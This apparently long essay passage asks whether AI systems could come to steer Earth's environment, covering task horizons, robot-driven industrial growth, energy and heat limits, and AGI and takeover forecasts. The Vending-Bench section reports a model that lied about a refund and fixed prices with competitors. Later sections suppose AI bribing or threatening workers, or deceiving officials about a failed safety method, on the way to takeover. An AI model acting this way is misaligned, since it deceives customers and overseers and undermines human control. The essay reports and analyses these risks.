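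These studies show that a machine can discover a long plan for a simulated world that it can restart thousands of times. Wolf and colleagues call the implications of their results modest because the environment is so simple. The models do not include species, rivers or elections. Policies take effect as soon as the agent chooses them, whereas a real carbon tax needs parliamentary approval. To train this way for the real Earth, an AI system would need a good enough model to practise on, and the concrete in Biosphere 2 suggests that such a model could easily omit something important.

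### Hours of work and decades of steering

General-purpose AI systems might not need thousands of attempts, because they bring knowledge from their training to a new problem. The best-known measure of how much work they can do without help comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate how its chance of success varies with that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an estimated 50% chance of completing.

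METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The suite contains too few long tasks to measure such models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take a person eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate many of those times. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are no harder ones to show where it would start to fail, and one or two results can move the estimate for that model by many hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 to 98 hours.

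An even chance of success is also far too low for most environmental work. METR reports a second horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. Extending the curve down to one-minute tasks gives a success rate between 96% and 97%. The true rate may well be higher, since a few faulty tasks would lower the whole curve, but no dam owner would accept a controller that failed at one simple job in thirty.

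METR measures the amount of work in a task, not how long the results take to appear, so comparing 16 hours with thirty years of full-time work (roughly 60,000 hours, or 3,750 times as long) overstates the gap. Looking after a newly planted forest may take a few days of decisions a year, separated by months of waiting. If a system can do each piece well and leave good notes, it might manage the forest for decades without facing a task longer than a week.

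Whether software that can do short tasks can also keep control for years depends mostly on whether its mistakes can be repaired. Suppose it makes one important decision a day and gets 1% of them wrong. As in Barak and Edelman's long chains of steps, it is almost certain to make at least one error within ten years. But if the operators or the software notice each error the next day and repair it, the river is off target on only about 37 days in that time. Irreversible mistakes then matter more than ordinary ones. If one error in a thousand does permanent damage, the chance of such damage is about 4% over ten years and 10% over thirty.

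That calculation assumes that errors are independent and soon visible, and many environmental errors are neither. Irrigation in a dry region can raise yields every season while salt builds up in the soil. Each day's watering looks correct by that day's measurements, but after fifteen years the crops fail. If the same AI model runs a hundred farms, it may also make the same mistake on all of them. Somebody has to set the task of checking for slow harm, and short tests don't measure the long-term judgment needed to choose such tasks.

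Simulated businesses give some evidence about whether AI systems can pursue a goal over a long period. In Vending-Bench, published by the company Andon Labs in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, none of which is hard on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried the task, but it broke down in some runs. In one, it misunderstood its situation, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Andon Labs found that such breakdowns did not coincide with the model running out of memory, so more memory alone would probably not prevent them.

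Newer models have been steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised a customer a refund it never sent and agreed with competitors to fix prices. It kept to its goal for the whole year, but the goal didn't include the honesty a real owner would presumably want. An AI system told to maximise a forest's stored carbon could be just as persistent and plant only eucalyptus, because its goal didn't include biodiversity.

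A simulated year of running a vending machine is little evidence of how well an AI system could steer an environment for decades. Daily sales soon show whether a price was too high, while a forester may wait half a lifetime to find out whether a mixture of trees can survive a hotter climate. Researchers can shorten the wait with a simulation, but only for the processes they know to include. For the rest, they need trials on real land, with measurements that begin before the software takes over and continue long enough for slow damage to appear. A trial that started this year in a newly planted oak wood could produce results on the seedlings by 2030, but not on the mature trees until the next century.

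## Whether artificial systems could run and grow without human workers

Software that managed an oak wood for a century would need its computers replaced many times. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. People still mine the materials for these chips, make and install them, and supply their electricity. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed treating the end of this dependence as a milestone. She would call an AI population "self-sufficient" if every human could die tomorrow and the AI systems, with their robots and factories, would still keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. This is stricter than Flint's test of whether a system keeps its power without people, because it also requires growth.

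### What a data centre depends on

Workers supply power plants with fuel, constantly balance supply and demand on the grid, and repair the lines that storms bring down. If they all stopped working, most grids would probably fail within days. Solar panels and batteries could keep some computers running for longer, until parts wore out. Some AI companies are building their own off-grid power supplies, but Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know little about how reliable these will be.

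AI also adds to the repair work because its sharp swings in power demand strain electrical equipment. According to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), the batteries that smooth out these swings have sometimes lasted only months or even weeks before operators had to replace them.

A data centre that once needed 60 engineers may now need only six, according to a design consultant quoted in IEEE Spectrum. Part of the reduction comes from owners hiring outside specialists for critical maintenance, so people employed by other companies still do some of the work.

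Replacing the chips is harder than keeping them running. Miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and other factories etch circuits onto the wafers with some of the most complicated machines ever built. Only a few companies can do each step, and their engineers learn much of the work from one another. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this unwritten knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be able to recover it by trial and error.

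Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs over time, since a system that needs a thousand workers could threaten or bribe them much more easily than one that needs ten million.

AI Impacts concludes that an AI system with long-term goals would take a huge risk by killing everybody before it had tested its ability to do all this work. People would probably notice such tests, because running a chip factory is hard to hide. This is a fairly good argument against sudden extinction, but a much weaker one against humans losing control. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over the world and still rely on people for physical tasks. Lee thinks that software directing workers through cameras and earpieces could in theory run a whole society at least a decade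 before robots could replace those workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

### What robots can do so far

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, which is growth of about 12% a year. Most of these robots are factory machines that repeat a few movements. As of May 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not yet very useful but disagree about why.

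Lee attributes the problem to the robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors, can pick up an egg without crushing it, and heal when cut. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee also cites sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. They worked well, and the company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have them.

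Cotra thinks the software is the main problem, and some evidence supports this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid metal fingers that have no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job and lacks only a competent controller.

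Independent tests of such controllers are much rarer than company videos. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, software controlled a simulated robot in 50 household tasks, such as tidying a room. The best entry scored about 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Newer systems may do considerably better, but a simulated robot never wears out, so even a perfect score would not answer Lee's objection about repairs. Data on how long humanoids work between breakdowns would be better evidence on that point.

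Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person nearby to carry the parts or clear a jam. The remaining tasks would still need a lot of people because they are scattered around the world, in mines and crawl spaces and on telephone poles.

### AI's share of AI research

AI has gone much further in software work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) concludes that AI can now automate a major part of AI research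 and speed up everyone doing the rest. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this isn't an outside assessment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

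An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that writing code may be easier to automate than judging what an experiment has shown.

Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why software work would be automated before physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, companies have plenty of records of how people do it, and it requires no lifting or balancing. Once a company has trained an AI that does research well, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas building a million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

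### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, expect physical industry to speed up after AI has automated cognitive work. They call this the industrial explosion and describe three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Software monitors the work through phones or sensors, advises each worker and reorganises factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would produce about twice as much, that better management would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these would multiply output by about 12, which they round to ten. The workforce estimate seems optimistic, since most of the world's workers already do manual jobs.

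In the second stage, robots and automated factories replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling would take:

- American manufacturers add about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
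- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry is expensive, which lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering might bring it back to about one.

They call their work a rough research note, and it isn't quite consistent, because at one point they conclude that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years".

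Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. In other industries, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve. When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than six years in total, so a physical limit would have to end the growth before then.

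The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings at this stage might take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. This is the weakest part of their case. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double quickly, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. A fruit fly makes only more fruit flies, and it needs food that other organisms have made.

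Binder has better evidence for the second stage. He used the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, and combined them with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. For an economy with a single product, the rate is

growth = (1 − a − d) / k,

where a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.5, growth is 0.8 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once.

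*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a fully automated economy would double in 9 months to 1.2 years if it reinvested everything, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed some of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers cheaper equipment and different production methods, and lowers the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. Economies don't grow this fast now because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it.

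These speeds apply to an economy already rebuilt around robots. Binder thinks the rebuilding would take several years. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The whole calculation assumes that AI can already do any cognitive job and that a robot able to replace a worker costs around $30,000. Raising the cost of robots and computing tenfold changes the result little, but the result would change a great deal if no robot could do the work at any price.

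### Bottlenecks, materials and permits

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's paper objected that it ignores Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up most of a process helps little if one part stays slow. Binder replies that workers could move to the tasks that still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved to those tasks, output could grow twentyfold before the economry ran short of workers. But this assumes that people are able and willing to take any job anywhere, such as a former accountant maintaining a pump at a mine in Chile, so the true figure is lower than 20, though probably still large.

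Binder's answer also means that machines could expand the economy enormously without being self-sufficient. An economy 20 times as large as today's could still shut down within weeks if its remaining human workers stopped working.

Machines could expand steel production without anyone automating unrelated jobs such as babysitting. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* suggests that automating computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots might be enough. Chip production is a more serious worry. One reader of Binder's series thought it could plausibly be the main bottleneck, but still considered it unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment and that companies could allow for the delays by starting to build more factories earlier, though he admitted that he hadn't examined the question in detail.

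Raw materials would become more expensive without necessarily running out. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that miners in an economy ten times larger would be working ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is held within ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring, since an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much.

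Oil is scarcer, and Binder thinks building an economy four times larger would use up most of what is left, while coal would last but damage the climate too much. Running everything on solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A solar panel also has to generate as much energy as it took to make before it can power the production of another, which one reader thought would limit a solar-powered factory. Another replied that this depends on present technology, because duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days.

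Permits could slow growth more. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new data centre can be running in a year, but its power supply may take a decade. Binder's estimates assume that a building ties up materials for an average of only six months before it comes into use. He expects places with strict rules to lose out, because builders would go to a neighbouring state or country that would let them build, and it would soon become far richer. He may be right that a single ban wouldn't stop growth, but that doesn't tell us how fast growth would be. A permissive country would still need machine tools, chips and lithography equipment from countries with stricter rules, at least for the first few doublings.

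Slow experiments are a problem mainly for the estimates of faster growth, because doubling every week would require many inventions, while doubling every year would require only capable AI and a durable robot. Testing whether a robot's elbow lasts ten years takes close to ten years, unless engineers trust a shorter test. Epoch AI thinks hardly anybody has studied how long particular inventions would take, even with abundant AI workers.

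It is also possible that nobody would want so many factories. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that rival states could spend without limit on weapons, or that the owners of the machines might have enormous projects of their own. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder to the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is, which seems right. Economic theory also supports the possibility, since Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if machines didn't also take over research.

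### Competing for land and energy

Growth of this kind could make people much richer or leave them with nothing to live on. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled what determines which outcome occurs. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he explains that for most of history, land was scarce and workers were plentiful. The Industrial Revolution made workers the scarce resource, and machines that can do all their work might end that scarcity.

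Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both work. In his simplest version, total output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α),

where T is the fixed supply of land and energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are how productive they are, and α measures how important land and energy are. Each kind increases when its members get more than they need for upkeep and declines when they get less.

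Suppose a person needs upkeep s_h and a machine needs s_m. In a world where people own everything and have multiplied up to their limit, a machine produces more than its upkeep only if

(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h.

If α is 0.3, machines have to produce at least 1.43 times as much as people for each unit of upkeep, because every extra worker, human or machine, has to share the same land. Machines that produce less than this take resources that could have supported people. If they produce more, the surplus allows the land to support more people than it could without machines, provided people still collect the rent.

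Korinek then lets machines become ever more productive. The number of humans and the value of an extra hour of their work both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, so machines receive only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that people need.
- Machines cannot do without something that only human labour can produce.

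People lose out when all three fail. The second condition almost certainly fails, because a field can hold either wheat or solar panels. A productive hectare of wheat yields about seven tonnes a year, enough calories for roughly 25 people. A solar farm on the same land in a sunny region might average 200 kilowatts, enough for 200 robots at Binder's figure of one kilowatt each. The comparison leaves out the energy needed to make the robots and run their software, but it shows why the owner of the field might stop renting it to farmers.

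Tens of millions of workers currently satisfy the third condition. If AI became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, only the first condition would remain, and people's survival would depend on property law and on their ability to enforce it against the people or systems doing the rest of the work.

The model overstates how population grows with income, since it assumes that people have more children as they get richer, and in most rich countries they have fewer. But its assumption that population falls as people get poorer still holds when they cannot afford food. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, shows that machines would not need human customers either, because they could in principle produce only for one another, without being conscious. His suggested policies include a guaranteed subsistence income, property rights reserved for humans, and steering technology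 in directions that help people. Applied to the environment, reserving property rights for humans would mean keeping some land, water and sunlight off the market.

### How soon waste heat would matter

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometres, so using 510 terawatts from sources other than sunlight would add an average of 1 watt per square metre, about a quarter of the heat that greenhouse gases from human activity now trap. Current estimates of climate sensitivity suggest this would eventually warm the planet by roughly 0.8°C.

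The technosphere uses about 20 terawatts, so it would have to grow by a factor of 25.5, or about 4.7 doublings, to reach 510 terawatts. Two more doublings would bring the added heat to 4 watts per square metre, as much as the greenhouse gases add.

| Doubling time of energy use | Years until 1 watt per square metre | Years until 4 watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 years | 23 | 33 |
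| 20 years | 93 | 133 |

World energy use has recently been growing by less than 2% a year. At that rate it doubles around every 40 years and would take almost two centuries to reach the first level. If total energy use instead followed Binder's schedule for electricity, with four years for the first doubling, two for the second and one for each after that, it would reach that level in about nine years. Excluding the part of the present 20 terawatts that already comes from sun, wind and water adds only a fraction of a doubling.

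Binder thinks the economy could become much larger while people still did one task in 20. If energy use grew in proportion, that economy would use about 400 terawatts. Machines could therefore warm the planet noticeably while they still depended on human workers. The heat would be much more intense near the factories. If the factories released 510 terawatts on 1% of the Earth's surface, that area would receive an extra 100 watts per square metre, over 40% of what the average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the sun.

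Fossil fuels would cause damage sooner, through carbon dioxide. If emissions doubled every year from today's level, they would take about two years to use up the 170 billion tonnes left in the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Solar power mostly avoids the extra heat but takes land. At 20 watts per square metre of solar farm, which is optimistic for today's panels, 510 terawatts would need about 25 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of North America. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a much larger expansion, to 100 trillion robots running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Panels that converted a fifth of the light would have to cover at least a quarter of the planet, nearly as much as all its land.

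This growth could warm the planet and reduce forest even if no machine or owner intended it, because each new factory would add heat or take land as a by-product, much as the first oxygen-producing bacteria changed the air. People could agree to limit both, but such agreements take time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after chemists warned about CFCs. Over 13 years, energy use would grow by a little over half if it doubled every 20 years, and about 8,000-fold if it doubled every year. The faster rate would bring it to nearly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so some other limit would stop the growth before governments reached an agreement.

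## When an overtaking could happen

Energy use that doubled every year would grow too fast for any treaty to keep up, but it would require machines that nobody has built, and estimates of when they will exist differ by decades. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when artificial systems will shape the environment more than humans do. Projections of data centres' electricity use are the nearest substitute for a forecast of artificial systems' footprint. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do various kinds of work bear on who makes the decisions, and warnings about humans losing control of the future bear on whose goals prevail.

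### Extrapolating AI's energy use

Data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, AI's footprint would rival that of people once data centres used 10 terawatts, half of what the whole technosphere uses today. Their power use would have to grow about 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings. At a yearly growth rate g, one doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow about 14% a year, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Much of this electricity doesn't run AI, so AI-focused centres may be a better starting point. The agency expects their electricity use to triple to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). That implies they used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. Their power use would have to double just over nine times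 from there to reach 10 terawatts.

| What grows, and how fast | Doubling time | Reaches 10 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, at the rate projected to 2030 (14%) | 5.2 years | about 2064 |
| All data centres, at 2025's rate (17%) | 4.4 years | about 2058 |
| AI-focused centres, at the rate projected to 2030 (25%) | 3.2 years | about 2054 |
| AI-focused centres, at 2025's rate (50%) | 1.7 years | about 2041 |
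| All data centres, at the AI-focused rate (50%) | 1.7 years | about 2038 |

Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres has more than tripled in 18 months. If the electricity use of AI-focused centres tripled every 18 months, it would reach 10 terawatts in about 2034, thirty years before the date in the first row.

None of these dates is a forecast, because even growth along the slowest curve would soon reach other limits. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours for data centres would be about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, which implies an average world supply of 3.6 terawatts. If that supply kept growing by 3% a year, as it did in 2025, data centres on the slowest curve would use all of it by about 2064. Before then, either their growth would have to slow or people would have to build power plants much faster than they do now.

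Growth also depends on supplies and investors. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last through at least 2027. Gas turbines and transformers are scarce, communities are opposing new sites, and technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves. The agency thinks these problems make faster expansion less likely before 2030, but it thinks demand could exceed its projections afterwards.

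The threshold of 10 terawatts is arbitrary too. If the technosphere's energy use kept growing at a little under 2% a year, it would roughly double by 2064, and 10 terawatts would be only a quarter of the total. Data centres' energy use also excludes the robots, farms and factories that AI might direct, so AI's footprint could overtake people's while data centres still used a small share of the world's energy. The IEA expects modest effects over the next decade. It estimates that economic growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while wider use of proven AI tools could save about 3%.

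### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Nobody seems to have forecast the share of important decisions about land and water that software will make. The available forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, which is an imperfect guide to how much it will control. A computer that follows a simple rule already decides when to close the gates of the Maeslant Barrier. An AI able to run a whole fisheries agency, on the other hand, might not be allowed to do so for years.

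The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, defines two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

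Three other forecasts use different definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, about 1,900 people were forecasting its AGI question in July 2026.

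| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system that can pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
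| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2116 |

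The last two rows show how much wording matters. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two questions should have similar answers, but the dates are 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so the median of 2050 implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Judging by recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

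Only Lifland and colleagues made their forecast after the publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report was the main reason they changed their minds. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated the company for 11 weeks. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

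METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

One company's results are a narrow basis for predicting such a big change, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Human researchers still direct the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell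 exactly how much. He said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extrapolates "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Another extrapolates researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and a third uses Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its tasks. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

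A calculation from August shows how much depends on the starting figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to know when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. If AI makes programming U times as fast, their simple model assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, estimated that U was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that U would have to reach 20. The wait is then

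5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which ends in May 2028. He thought U could hardly be lower than 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees had reported a speed-up of 4 in April, which would move it to autumn 2027. People who agree about everything except how useful AI is today can therefore differ by two and a half years.

Other readers of METR's report disagree about how much to infer from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 is slightly below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

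Organisations would then have to give the AI decisions to make. Power companies might do so almost immediately, since their software already trades every few minutes. A ministry whose officials must by law sign each fishing quota would take longer. If an AI able to do all white-collar work arrived in 2028 and organisations adopted it as quickly as a software update, it could be making most consequential environmental decisions by the early 2030s. If adoption took roughly forty years, as electrification did in factories, people would still be making many of those decisions in the 2060s.

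### The point of no return

People might lose the chance to prevent an AI takeover years before any AI is visibly in charge. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, calls this the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them. For example, AI might earn so much money that politicians refuse to slow it down or keep it out of powerful positions, or AI persuasion tools might make politics so tribal that no government takes warnings seriously. Kokotajlo allows that people could lose their ability to reduce the risks gradually, and that this may have already begun.

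In another essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before economic growth speeds up. Growth would speed up only after companies had designed new products, built factories and displaced older firms. The point of no return would also follow from AI's abilities, but possibly from different ones and after a different delay. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still direct a political faction from behind the scenes. It wouldn't need an army either. If its makers' safety method had failed, it might only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway.

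His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. Someone watching only economic statistics in 1700 would have seen nothing unusual.

Measures of footprint would lag in the same way. The IEA projects that data centres will use an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030, about half a percent of the technosphere's present energy use, so energy figures would not reveal a point of no return reached that year.

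Kokotajlo says his arguments aren't conclusive and that growth could come first. The colonial example is also an imperfect comparison, because European settlers could grow their own food, whereas AI systems still depend on human workers. People might therefore keep some leverage after the point he describes. His definition concerns a fairly small group of people who work on AI risk, and they could lose their influence without humanity losing its own. The point would also be hard to recognise at the time, as it was for the river authority's board.

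### Dates and odds for losing control

Some people have put dates on machines taking control in general, but not on their taking control of the environment in particular. The best-known dates come from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. 80,000 Hours summarizes it as reaching AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that AI with the wrong goals could turn on people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That schedule is very fast, since even Binder expects rebuilding the economy around robots to take several years.

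METR's report prompted even earlier estimates. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. According to the Japanese news page HeadTopics, Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its present pace. Mowshowitz himself considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely.

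Lifland's warning prompted questions about what "losing control" meant. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others use it to mean something like gradual disempowerment. Without a definition, nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the warning was right.

Surveys ask a more precise question but get inconsistent answers. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers gave a median chance of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, although the more specific event cannot be more likely than the general one. A third version of the question, limited to the next hundred years, had a median of 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate for permanent disempowerment by 2070 to above 10%.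 Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report lower medians for AI causing human extinction by 2100, with 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction is a narrower event than disempowerment, because people could lose control and still survive.

An AI that had permanently disempowered humanity would presumably also decide what happened to forests and rivers, so these are rough odds for the most extreme kind of overtaking by goals. They leave out milder cases, such as software that overrode people's decisions about one river while people still governed everything else.

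### A thousand years ahead

The possibilities over centuries are too varied for a single predicted date to be very useful. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year, and calculated that in 3,200 years humanity would be using as much power as the sun gives off. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) aimed for a way of imagining the future that relied less on extrapolation, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets.

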